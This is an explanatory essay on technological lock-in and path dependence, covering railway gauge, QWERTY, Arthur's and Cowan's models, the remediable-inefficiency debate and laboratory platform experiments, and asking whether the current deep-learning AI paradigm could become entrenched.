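# Technological lock-in and path dependence in competing technical designs

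## What technological lock-in is and why it matters for AI

Technological lock-in occurs when a design remains the standard largely because so many people already use it. The textbook example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. On over half of the world's railways it is 4 feet 8½ inches, a width that dates back to horse-drawn coal carts. The English engineer George Stephenson knew this gauge from the tramways that served a few mines near Newcastle, and he used it for his steam railways without working out what the best width would be. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, though in the late nineteenth century a sizeable minority wanted a narrower one. But new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, whatever their engineers thought, and passenger trains now run on Stephenson's gauge at 300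 kilometres an hour.

Economists began studying such cases seriously in the 1980s because they seemed to contradict the assumption that competition picks the best product. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where one way of building systems is far ahead of its rivals. Several mechanisms, which people often lump together as "lock-in", determine whether an approach can keep such a lead when its merits no longer justify it, and when that lead becomes hard to reverse.

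### The basic terms

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, an article on the keyboard layout, Paul David (1985) added that the decisive events can be far in the past and result more from chance than from any systematic force. Railway gauge is an example. Puffert argues that if Stephenson had learned his trade on almost any other mining tramway, the later history of gauge would have been different all over the world.

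Path dependence usually comes from increasing returns to adoption, which means that the more people have adopted a design, the more attractive it becomes to the next adopter. For example, every office that bought a QWERTY typewriter gave trainee typists another reason to learn QWERTY. The economist Brian Arthur built a theory of competing technologies on this property. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Scott Page credits Arthur with turning the general rule that markets choose the best technology into one that holds only under certain conditions.

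Increasing returns can come from a design's makers or its users. Makers learn by doing, so a design gets cheaper or better as it is built and used. According to Robin Cowan, whose work Puffert summarises, the light-water reactor (a nuclear reactor that uses ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons) stayed dominant for so long partly because engineers had so much experience with it that it remained the rational choice for the next plant. Users benefit from the network effect, which means that each user gains when other people use the same design. A railway, for example, gains whenever a neighbouring line adopts its gauge, because wagons can then run through without unloading.

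Switching cost is what an adopter, or all adopters together, must spend to move from one design to another. It can be much higher for some adopters than for others. David notes that by the 1890s typewriter makers could fit a different keyboard cheaply, while retraining typists was expensive, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists. Strong network effects add a coordination cost, since a railway that converts alone cuts itself off from its neighbours. In the notebook page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that staying with the old technology is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody does better by moving alone, unless the present value of the gain from the new technology exceeds the switching cost. Shalizi adds that this equilibrium is not Pareto-efficient, meaning that some other arrangement would leave at least one person better off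 and nobody worse off.

Lock-in is a self-sustaining state in which small incentives no longer move adopters to another design. Some writers define it more strictly. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, treats lock-in as a past choice that "effectively renders alternative future choices inaccessible". Few historical cases would meet that definition. Even the Great Western Railway in Britain gave up its own gauge in 1892, after more than half a century. The first definition fits the historical record better, and it also covers beneficial lock-in, as when a common gauge lets a wagon cross a continent.

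A dominant design is the form of a technology that nearly all makers and users settle on. Around 1900, the dominant design in the American typewriter industry was an upright machine with a four-row QWERTY keyboard, which the trade called "the Universal". A dominant design is not necessarily locked in. It may lead because it is better than the alternatives, and lose its place as soon as a better one appears.

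### David's three conditions

David attributed QWERTY's persistence to three features of the typing business. The first, which he called technical interrelatedness, was that the parts of a system have to fit one another, as the keyboard had to match the layout the typist had memorized. The second was economies of scale, because the whole system of machines, typists and typing schools became cheaper to use as more people settled on the same layout. The third, which he called the quasi-irreversibility of investment, was that a typist who had learned one layout could not trade that skill for another.

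Railways meet the same conditions and show why all of them matter. Puffert points out that none of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in service, so durable equipment cannot explain why the gauge survives. It survives because wheels and track wear out at different times, and each new part has to fit the old parts around it. To change gauge, a railway would have to replace everything at once and persuade its neighbours to do the same. Interrelated parts and returns to common use thus make gradual change impractical and sudden change expensive, and sunk investment adds to the cost. By contrast, a factory that keeps an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it shows only a trivial form of path dependence, which ends when the machine wears out.

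### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three claims about lock-in: that history determined the outcome, that the outcome is hard to change, and that it is worse than an alternative. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, a country may drive on the left because of a historical accident and find it very expensive to switch, yet be no worse off than if it drove on the right.

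The case that history shaped the standard railway gauge is strong. Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines, proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. After two centuries, it is also clear that the standard gauge is hard to abandon. It is harder to establish that the gauge is inferior. Many railway engineers today think it is too narrow, but they do not think the gain in operating efficiency would repay the cost of conversion.

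Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of path dependence, based their case on this difference between an outcome being worse and being worth changing. They argued in 1995 that the problem for economic theory would be remediable inefficiency, meaning an inferior outcome that people could replace for less than they would gain. They thought such inefficiency would seldom last, because whoever owned the better design could profit by steering buyers towards it. In their view, an outcome is not inefficient in any useful sense if the remedy costs more than it brings in, which conflicts with Shalizi's wording above. Puffert replies that the cases which interest historians mostly involve poor foresight. Adopters could not know which design would turn out better, and by the time they found out, the remedy had become too expensive. David also argued, in *Path dependence, its critics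 and the quest for 'historical economics'*, that the critics had misjudged what path dependence implies for policy.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as inefficiency, but it also has a practical side. A government or firm can use Liebowitz and Margolis's test to decide whether to switch now, but not to learn whether a little money or patience earlier would have avoided the problem. Their argument also assumes that a supplier can capture the gain from a better design. If part of the harm from a technology falls on people who neither make nor buy it, as it may in an accident, no supplier can capture the full gain from a safer design, so the market pressure towards that design is weaker.

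The three claims also need different evidence. Showing that history decided an outcome requires something like a rerun, or comparable places where events went differently. Persistence is evident when adopters pass over an option they would have chosen if they were starting afresh. Showing that the winning design is inferior requires comparing it with a rival that lost and so never received the same investment, which usually makes this claim the least certain of the three.

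### Technological paradigms and AI paradigms

Competition in AI involves more than single products or standards. A useful concept for describing it is the technological paradigm, which *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) developed by extending the idea of a scientific paradigm to engineering. According to *Technological Paradigms, Patterns of Learning And Development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1994), a technological paradigm includes a body of knowledge, part of it tacit, which is held in people and organisational routines and which no blueprint fully captures. It also includes shared rules of thumb for doing things and improving them, and usually a basic model of the artifact, which engineers modify step by step. The paper's example is the airplane, which engineers improved over time along a few familiar measures, such as take-off weight, speed and range. Dosi calls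 such a course of improvement a technological trajectory.

Learning within a paradigm affects lock-in because it is both local and cumulative. Engineers mostly explore techniques close to those they already use, and they build on past experience. Cimoli and Dosi conclude that producers at any given time have little scope for substituting one technique for another. When circumstances change, a firm can't switch to an alternative until someone has developed it.

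An AI paradigm is similarly a shared architecture, training method, and set of tools and skills for building AI systems. The dominant paradigm in late 2026 is based on deep learning, in which developers train a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers, by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these systems in stages. Most leading systems use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network identify the parts of its input that matter most for the task. In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, and often images and audio. It learns from text mainly by predicting what comes next. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

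Developers then post-train the model, relying heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a computer program runs. This kind of training has produced reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Adding tools such as a web browser and a memory turns the system into an agent, which can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, but during 2025 they came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The large language model nevertheless remains the core of the paradigm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude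 Fable 5.1, published in September, still describes the company's latest and most capable model as a large language model.

Rivals exist, and three of them attract particular attention:

- State-space models, of which Mamba is a prominent example, replace attention with a running summary of fixed size, so that the time they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains.
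- Diffusion models for text and code, one subject of the survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), start from noise or blanks and refine a whole passage in several rounds, where the standard model writes one piece after another.
- World models learn how an environment changes and, in the version that the computer scientist Yann LeCun favours, what will follow from an agent's own actions. LeCun left Meta to build them and considers large language models a dead end, as reported by Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

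The switching cost for each of these alternatives depends a good deal on which part of the standard approach it changes. A state-space layer can replace some attention layers while most of the training process stays the same, and hybrids such as Jamba already combine the two. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* suggests that state-space models may become a component alongside transformers rather than a replacement for them. World models change what the system learns, and therefore much of the data and skill needed to build it. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, notes that even advocates of world models define them in several ways.

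### The question for AI

Aligning an AI system means making it act as people intend. Some paradigms may make this easier than others, for instance because developers can more readily inspect how the resulting systems reach their decisions. If so, it matters whether an early lead could lock in a worse paradigm, and how long the window of influence (the period in which a modest effort can still change which design prevails) would stay open. However, the rivals have had far less development than the leading approach, so their behaviour at full scale is partly guesswork, and one of them might prove harder to align.

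The mechanisms of lock-in are plausible in AI, but how strong they are is an empirical question. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how AI models, development tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills reinforce one another. It finds openings for other paths, especially where standards have not yet settled. According to *Expert Assessment*, the spread of an architecture such as the transformer shapes industry standards, teaching and research priorities, and biases practitioners and policymakers towards methods that need a lot of computing. The concern there is environmental damage, but a safer paradigm could lose ground for the same reasons as a cleaner one.

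Writers on AI risk also use "lock-in" to mean the entrenchment of particular values or rulers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state until institutions no longer serve them, with no practical way back. These scenarios concern who holds power and to what ends, whereas design lock-in concerns how developers build AI systems. Design lock-in could happen in a well-governed society, and a tyranny could use systems built on any paradigm. One of Jedlička's objections is that the scenarios consider only feedback that reinforces a trend and leave out the opposition and conflict that might slow or reverse it. The same objection would apply to an account of design lock-in that counted only the leading design's advantages and ignored regulation, disappointment or a new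 invention.

There are several kinds of evidence on how designs become locked in. Mathematical models show what can happen under stated assumptions, but not how often it does. In laboratory experiments, researchers can repeat the same choice many times, but only with small groups and small stakes. Case histories, chiefly those of nuclear reactors and of the insecure foundations of computing, involve real stakes, but each happened only once. In statistical studies of clean and polluting technologies, researchers look for a pattern across many decisions. Publications and engineering tests of rival architectures provide evidence from AI research itself, which is the most directly relevant to AI but covers the shortest period.

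## Mathematical models of competing technologies

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall reasoned that if several firms competed and each one's costs fell as it grew, one of them would take the whole market. He could not say which, because that depended on who got a good start. Brian Arthur took up the problem in the early 1980s. He followed adopters one at a time and let small events decide their order, rather than comparing the possible end states. Four leading journals rejected his paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur*, before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. By Page's count it now has more than 13,000 citations.

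### Arthur's model

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Adopters come to the market one by one, when their old equipment fails, so they cannot wait. Each adopter knows exactly what A and B offer at that moment, picks the better one and keeps it for good. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or promote it.

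The adopters are of two types, R and S, in equal numbers. R adopters have a natural preference for A and S adopters for B, but both types also gain from earlier adoptions:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S adopter | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. The natural preferences mean that aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds to the payoff. They are positive under increasing returns, zero under constant returns, and negative under diminishing returns, as with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive once the best dam sites are gone.

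An observer of this market knows all the payoffs but not the order in which R and S adopters will arrive. Arthur calls the events that determine this order "historical small events", meaning events too fine-grained for the observer's model to include. They need not be inherently random, but to the observer each arrival is like the toss of a fair coin.

A's lead is d = nA − nB. At first every R adopter chooses A and every S adopter chooses B, so the lead follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability. Under constant returns the walk goes on forever, but the lead typically grows only with the square root of the number of adopters, so it becomes negligible as a share of the market and the two technologies end up with half each. Diminishing returns also produce an even split, but by adding reflecting barriers to the walk. If A gets far enough ahead, its payoff falls so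 low that even R adopters choose B, which pushes the lead back.

Increasing returns create two absorbing barriers in d, A's lead over B in number of adopters (nA − nB). An R adopter prefers A as long as aR + r·nA > bR + r·nB, or equivalently d > −(aR − bR)/r. R adopters switch to B if d falls below that threshold, and S adopters switch to A if d rises above (bS − aS)/s. After either switch, both types choose the leading technology, so its lead grows with every new adopter and the other technology gains no more.

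The distances to the two barriers give each technology's chance of winning. Let U = (bS − aS)/s be the lead A needs in order to win, and L = (aR − bR)/r the lead B needs. Each step between the barriers is a fair bet, so the lead, averaged over all possible histories, stays at zero. If A wins with probability p, the walk ends at U with probability p and at −L with probability 1 − p. Hence pU − (1 − p)L = 0, which gives p = L/(L + U). Putting in the payoffs and multiplying top and bottom by r·s:

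p = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]

A is more likely to win if R adopters strongly prefer it, because B then needs a larger lead before they will choose it.

Arthur drew four conclusions about competition under increasing returns. The winner may be the worse technology, even though every adopter chose rationally. The outcome is inflexible, because once one technology is far enough ahead, a small tax or subsidy changes nobody's choice. It is also unpredictable, because knowing the payoffs completely gives the probability p but not the result. Finally, the process is non-ergodic, meaning that small events do not average out, so two histories that differ only in who arrived when can end with opposite winners. Under diminishing returns, the outcome is efficient, flexible and predictable, and small events do not matter.

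### An even contest

Puffert reproduces example payoffs from Arthur. Each type of adopter initially gets 10 from its preferred technology and 8 from the other, and each adoption adds 0.1 to the payoff of the technology adopted. The preference is worth 2, so a lead of about 20 adoptions (2 divided by 0.1) cancels it and the market locks in. If A and B start level, each wins half the time. If A leads by 10, it needs a net gain of 10 more adoptions to lock in and B needs a net gain of 30, so A wins 75% of the time. By a standard result on random walks, a contest that starts level lasts 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions on average, so the lead can change hands many times before the market locks in.

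Now suppose a government pays 0.5 to everyone who adopts B, beginning with the first adopter. The R adopters' preference for A shrinks from 2 to 1.5, and the S adopters' preference for B grows from 2 to 2.5. B now needs a lead of only 15 to win and A needs 25, which cuts A's chance of winning from 50% to 37.5%. The same payment has no effect if it begins when A already leads by 60. That lead is worth 6 to an S adopter, who therefore gets 4 more from A than from B despite preferring B. A subsidy must exceed 4 to attract even this adopter, and the threshold rises by 0.1 with every further adoption of A.

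Just clearing the threshold isn't enough either, because R adopters still choose A, and two or three of them in a row would put the threshold out of reach again. A standing subsidy of 6 would restore even odds, and one above 8 would attract both types of adopter. Arthur described this as policy on a razor's edge, because small subsidies fail to revive the losing technology and large ones drive out the leader. A government that wanted to keep both technologies in use, as with road and rail, would find it hard to set the right subsidy. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (2009) later extended the model by simulating a market of 20,000 adopters in which an outside push breaks a lock-in and the two technologies may return to a balance.

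The even odds in this example depend on equal numbers of R and S adopters. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the formula for unequal numbers. A's chance of winning rises to about 83% if 52% of arrivals are R adopters, and to about 98% if 55% are. Small events therefore decide the outcome only when the two groups are nearly equal in size. In most other contests, the technology that suits the majority of early adopters wins, and the important question is whether later adopters want the same thing.

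Arthur thought changing needs were the most common cause of lock-in. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language of the 1950s. The model can represent this without any element of chance, as a run of R adopters followed only by S adopters. With the payoffs above, 21 R adopters at the start are enough to make every later S adopter choose A, although each would have been better off if the first 21 had chosen B.

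### A better design that never gets started

In the even contest neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also gave an example in which one of them is. All adopters are now of the same type, and the payoffs from A and B rise at different speeds:

| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
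| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

Technology A gives each adopter a payoff of 10 + 0.1n and technology B gives 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of earlier adoptions of that technology. The first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 4. Each adoption of A raises its payoff by 0.1 and leaves B's at 4, so every later adopter also chooses A. Yet if 100 people adopt, their payoffs total 1,495 when they all choose A and would total 1,885 if they all chose B. B gives the larger total whenever there are more than 61 adopters.

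Strictly speaking, this is lock-in without path dependence, since A wins whatever the order of arrival. The example still shows how the cost of a remedy grows as more people adopt A. Suppose a government pays each adopter just enough to make up B's disadvantage, until B wins without help. At the start, the first adopter of B needs a subsidy of 6, the next 5.7, and so on for 20 adopters, at a total cost of 63. If 50 people have already adopted A, its payoff has reached 15. The first adopter of B then needs 11, and the government must pay 37 adopters a total of about 207. These sums are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and are not estimates for any real technology.

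The benefit of switching shrinks at the same time. With 100 adopters in all, if the first 50 choose A, the remaining 50 would get a total of 872.5 by staying with A but only 567.5 by starting again with B. A switch raises the total only if it comes within the first 19 adoptions of A. After that, the remaining adopters would get less from B, the better technology, even though it would have yielded 390 more than A if everyone had chosen it from the beginning. In a larger market, switching remains beneficial for longer. After 50 adoptions of A, a switch raises the total if more than 111 adopters are still to come.

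### Choosing between designs of unknown merit

In Arthur's model, adopters know what each technology currently offers, which is often unrealistic for a new technology. A far-sighted planner might also do better than individuals who each consider only their own payoff. Robin Cowan studied both points together in a 1987 thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*.

Cowan's model is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines, does not know which pays best, and can find out only by playing them. In Cowan's version the machines are technologies, and a central authority chooses one to use in each period. Using a technology improves it and gives the authority some evidence of how good it is. The authority wants to maximise the expected value of all future adoptions, with later gains discounted, so it is willing to accept a poor result now for what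 it may learn.

Such an authority does better on average than a free market, but Cowan proved that it cannot guarantee that the better technology wins. If the better technology has bad luck in its first few trials, the authority lowers its estimate of it and turns to the rival, which then improves with use. Trying the neglected technology again would mean accepting a worse expected result now for a likely reward that shrinks as the rival improves. Eventually the authority is right, given what it knows, to stop testing the better technology, and it then gets no new evidence that could correct its estimate.

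With increasing returns, the authority eventually reaches a point after which one technology takes the whole market. Without them, it can never rule out returning to a technology it has dropped, because its current favourite could still perform poorly. Cowan's simulations also suggested that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner and make the inferior technology more likely to be locked in. Cowan did not prove this conjecture, but it is plausible because faster learning leaves less time to correct a first impression.

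Adopters who choose for themselves do worse, since none of them has a reason to experiment for the benefit of the rest. If a better design works 60% of the time and a worse one works 50% of the time, and each is tried once, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better design fails and the worse one works. If everyone then picks the design with the best average record, they will use the worse one forever, because its average can never fall to the better design's average of zero. This lock-in can occur without increasing returns because nobody tries the better design again.

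*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that short-sighted agents can nearly all end up with the bad option even when they start with many observations of each. If the two options are close in quality, the guaranteed minimum chance of this failure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of initial observations, so quadrupling the observations only halves it. Agents avoid the failure if, for example, they all happen to be optimistic about the good option and pessimistic about the bad one. But according to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), which surveys later proofs, some chance of failure is typical when agents only exploit what they already know. That chance disappears in models where each agent can eventually learn the best option alone.

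### When lock-in fails to occur

In Arthur's model, lock-in depends on returns that keep rising. Arthur noted that if learning runs out and payoffs level off, the two technologies can share the market. In the even contest above, the natural preference is worth 2. If adoption could never add more than 1.5 to a technology's payoff, no lead would be large enough to overcome that preference, and R and S adopters would keep choosing different technologies.

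Even where returns keep rising, lock-in may take longer than the market lasts. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters. With the returns parameters halved to 0.005, lock-in often did not happen within that population. Halving the returns doubles the lead that a technology needs, and in a random walk, doubling the lead quadruples the average number of adoptions before one side reaches it. In the even contest, the average would go from 400 to 1,600. A theorem that one technology wins "eventually" may therefore have little bearing on a market with few buyers, or on one that a new invention will soon make obsolete.

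Differences between users have a similar effect. If S adopters' preference for B were worth 4 instead of 2, A would need a lead of 40 to win them over. Arthur's historical example is cotton spinning, where the ring and mule machines shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule could handle more, and manufacturers had access to different cotton. When every adopter has slightly different preferences, the odds shift gradually instead of changing at sharp barriers. Arthur thought whether one technology then takes the whole market depends crucially on how far people's preferences are correlated.

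Arthur's adopters also choose only once. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) drops this assumption for a contest between an established technology and a challenger. Its users can abandon a technology or use both at once, and they adopt one only after repeated experience with it within a limited period. Using both lets people learn the challenger without first giving up the established one. But a user whose experiences with the challenger are too far apart may never learn it well enough to adopt it.

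Foresight can help adopters avoid a bad lock-in, but it can also speed lock-in up. People who can see which technology will be better in the long run may choose it early. However, where each adopter gains from later adoptions as well as earlier ones, as with a communication standard, everyone wants to choose whatever they think the others will choose. Arthur pointed out that an expectation with little basis can then fulfil itself.

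### The dispute over remediable inefficiency

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis based their criticism on who is supposed to know the numbers in Arthur's table. They divided path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like a childhood habit of parting one's hair on the left. In the second, a choice turns out badly, though it was the best one given what people knew. In the third, a better path is or was known and feasible, but people failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis regard this remediable inefficiency as the only form of path dependence that conflicts with standard economics.

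Liebowitz and Margolis argued that Arthur's example produces remediable inefficiency only under very restrictive conditions. Suppose that payoffs depend on the final number of adopters, and that everyone knows the payoff table and expects more than 30 people to adopt. It is then stable for everyone to choose B, and nobody has reason to regret the choice. It is also stable for everyone to choose A, because anyone who adopted B alone would get only 4. If payoffs depend only on earlier adoptions, as Arthur intended, anyone who noticed the upward trend would prefer to wait and let others go first. Arthur avoids this problem by assuming that adopters' old equipment forces them to choose. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that in a real market something has to persuade people to go first, and that it will often also lead them to the better technology.

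Liebowitz and Margolis had ownership in mind. If A and B are places where firms could settle, and each firm gains from having neighbours, the owner of the land at B can offer the first firms low rents, or even pay them to come, and recover the money from the rents of later arrivals. The owner at A can do the same, but B creates more wealth in the end, so its owner can afford to spend more. For 100 firms, Liebowitz and Margolis put the most that A's owner could profitably spend at 1,450. Their figure for B, 2,090, includes one step too many; the correct sum is 1,750, still well above the figure for A. They suggested that patents and copyrights let the owner of a technology act as the landowner does, and that this might be an important and neglected function of the patent system.

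Arthur considered a remedy of this kind in 1983 and found it only partly effective. Latecomers can easily get around a patent on one precise variant of a technology, while a patent on the whole technology, such as steam propulsion for cars, would discourage others from exploring it. The landowner's solution therefore works best where one owner can control the entire design without slowing its development, and is much harder to apply to a published method that anybody may use.

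David objected that the three degrees rank outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. Some path-dependent processes always reach an efficient outcome, and history only determines which one. David also thought that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined the remediable case so narrowly that almost nothing fits it. If everyone knows of a change that would leave them better off even after all the costs of organising it, rational people will make the change, so the old state was never locked in. For David, as for Arthur, a system is locked in only if freeing it takes an outside force.

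David's reply also considers the cost of coordinating a switch, which a different initial choice might have avoided. The reasons for entering a bad state may differ from the reasons for staying in it, because the people who needed to coordinate at the start may not yet have existed or understood that they had a common interest. Meanwhile, people patch the existing system, as programmers did when they repaired old software before the year 2000. Economists count such repairs as productive investment, but David regarded some of them as the deferred cost of an earlier mistake. He added that a problem private parties cannot solve may still have a public remedy, although that remedy could cost more than it is worth.

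Puffert accepts much of what Liebowitz and Margolis say about forward-looking behaviour, but points out that suppliers may lack foresight as much as adopters do. A may become locked in because everyone, including the owner of B, believes A will remain better. Puffert notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow had already described Arthur's approach as applying to situations where expectations rest on limited information. Liebowitz and Margolis would class these as second-degree cases, and therefore not inefficient in any meaningful sense, but Puffert and David do not think this makes them unimportant.

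Cowan's model fits awkwardly into the same scheme because it involves both second-degree and third-degree losses. Liebowitz and Margolis classed it as third-degree because a planner could improve on the market by running experiments that no individual adopter would pay for. That is correct for the losses the planner could avoid. But the planner also sometimes ends up with the worse technology, and that loss is second-degree because nobody in the model knows enough to prevent it.

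### Which assumptions decide the matter

Whether a market locks in depends mainly on how large the returns to adoption are relative to the differences between users, and on whether those returns continue long enough. Researchers can at least try to measure both. Whether the market locks in to a worse design depends more on what people know about a design that hardly anyone has used, and on this point the two sides of the dispute address different situations. Liebowitz and Margolis are persuasive about markets in which a better product already exists, its advantages are visible and somebody owns it. Their argument is much weaker for a design whose merits would appear only after years of development.

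In Arthur's example of an inefficient outcome, establishing B from the start costs 63, of which 46.5 goes to the first ten adopters. At that point B's payoff is still only 7, against 10 for A. A sponsor has to spend nearly three-quarters of the money while the evidence still favours A, and owning B does not help a sponsor who doesn't believe in it.

But the sponsor does not need to be certain that B will improve quickly. Suppose that B might improve by 0.3 per adoption, or only by 0.1, as A does, and that ten trials would reveal which. If B is slow, a market of 100 adopters loses 150 in total from the trials. If B is fast and everyone then adopts it, they gain 390. The trials are worth making whenever the chance that B is fast exceeds about 28%, although no single adopter would volunteer for them. This threshold depends entirely on the invented payoffs, and it would be higher if there were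 several doubtful designs to test. Arthur made the same point about policy, noting that being locked in to an inferior technology has obvious costs, but so does exploring many unknown ones.

Nobody can observe the true payoffs of an undeveloped design. Liebowitz and Margolis object that a claim such as "electric cars would now be better if engineers had worked on them since 1900" cannot be demonstrated or refuted, because it depends on what people would have learned from that work. They are right about individual cases of this kind, but the objection also applies to the claim that the winner was the best available. Both they and Arthur concluded that only empirical work could show how often the theory applies.

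## Laboratory experiments on getting stuck with the worse option

In real markets, nobody can observe what a losing design would have been worth. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs, and so knows which option is worse and how large a head start it had.

Most of the experiments are about platforms, which are places or systems where two groups of users meet, such as buyers and sellers on an auction site. Each group benefits when more of the other group is there. A market "tips" when nearly everyone ends up on one platform.

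### The first test

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested the account of lock-in they found in David's article. In their reading, QWERTY won because its head start led users to expect it to win, and the expectation fulfilled itself. They were struck by how few modern examples economists had found. Most textbooks relied on the keyboard and the contest between the Betamax and VHS video formats.

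Each market had four players, two of each type, such as buyers and sellers. In every period, the players chose a platform at the same time, without talking, and paid an access fee. They earned more if players of the other type chose the same platform, and usually less if the other player of their own type did, because the two competed. Each contest between two platforms lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five periods, and players could choose either one for the last ten.

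The payoffs appear in Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, who later repeated the experiment. After subtracting the access fees, they are:

| Who else is on the player's platform | Game 1, better platform | Game 1, worse platform | Game 2, better platform | Game 2, worse platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody of the other type | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One of the other type and the competitor | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
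| One of the other type only | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Both of the other type and the competitor | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Both of the other type only | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

All four players do better if they all use the better platform than if they all use the worse one. But when everyone is on the worse platform, a player who switches alone sees their payoff fall from 7 to 1 in the first game and from 8 to 1 in the second. In theory, the market could therefore stay on either platform.

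Hossain and Morgan ran sixty laboratory contests between platforms, and their subjects "never got stuck on the inferior platform", according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*. The blog concluded that the theory of lock-in to a worse product should probably be abandoned, except possibly for languages, where switching is difficult. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, summarized the finding as "the market always goes to the superior platform".

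That summary is too broad, because the payoffs made escape fairly easy. If one player of each type leaves the worse platform at the same moment, both still get 7 in the first game and 8 in the second, while the two left behind drop to 5 or 6. The better platform was also the better choice for a player with no idea what the others would do. Against three opponents who each toss a coin, it yields an average of 5.4 in the first game, compared with 3.9 for the worse platform, and 5.9 compared with 5.1 in the second. By contrast, a buyer of real technology who is unsure what others will do usually finds the established design safer.

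### A replication that broke down

Heggedal and Helland recruited 108 business students in Norway. Of these, 48 played the original games with the original software and instructions, and their choices reproduced the earlier result. In the last of three contests, 97% of choices went to the better platform, and all four members of a market chose it in 88% of periods.

The other 60 students played with one payoff changed in each game. A player on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no competitor, such as the only seller facing two buyers, now earned 19 instead of 8 in the first game and 20 instead of 9 in the second. By standard theory, this should make no difference. Such a position cannot last, because the competitor earns almost nothing alone on the other platform and would gain by coming back. The change also left every player's best response to the others' choices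 unchanged.

Yet coordination broke down, with the better platform's share in the last contest falling to 36% and all four players choosing it together in only 6% of periods. Players did not settle on the worse platform either, as 27% of them changed their choice from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland therefore say that these failures are not "QWERTY" outcomes. The players were closer to never agreeing on a standard than to agreeing on a bad one.

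Heggedal and Helland's best explanation is that people repeat choices that have paid well. A player who once got 19 on the worse platform kept going back, although each player earned only 7 when everyone chose it. They also considered whether players were avoiding risk, but rejected this because coordination failed just as badly in the first game, where the better platform was still less risky by their measure. This argument is weaker than it looks, because against opponents who chose by coin toss, the better platform's advantage in the first game shrank from 1.5 to about 0.1. A player unsure what the others would do therefore had almost no reason to prefer it.

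The replication also contradicts the claim that a head start for the worse platform does no harm. Some groups began the first game with a monopoly for the worse platform and others with a monopoly for the better one. Under the original payoffs, the better platform's share in the last contest was 93% in the former groups and 99% in the latter, so the head start did not come close to trapping the market. Under the changed payoffs, the shares were 24% and 51%. Both differences are statistically significant, though each is based on only four or five markets per starting condition. In a regression on all the contests, an initial monopoly for the worse platform reduced the chance of choosing the better one by 9 percentage points under the original payoffs and 11 under the changed ones, though the 9-point estimate is less certain.

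Platform games may also make it unusually easy for groups to reach the best outcome. Heggedal and Helland point out that groups often fail to do so in other laboratory coordination games, such as the stag hunt, in which joint effort has the highest payoff but is risky for anyone who tries it alone.

### When rivals survive

Hossain and Morgan then worked with Dylan Minor to study when markets tip to a single platform. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), they used markets of four or eight players, in four contests of 15 periods each. They designed half of the markets to tip and half to support both platforms, but nearly all tipped, even when the two platforms were identical.

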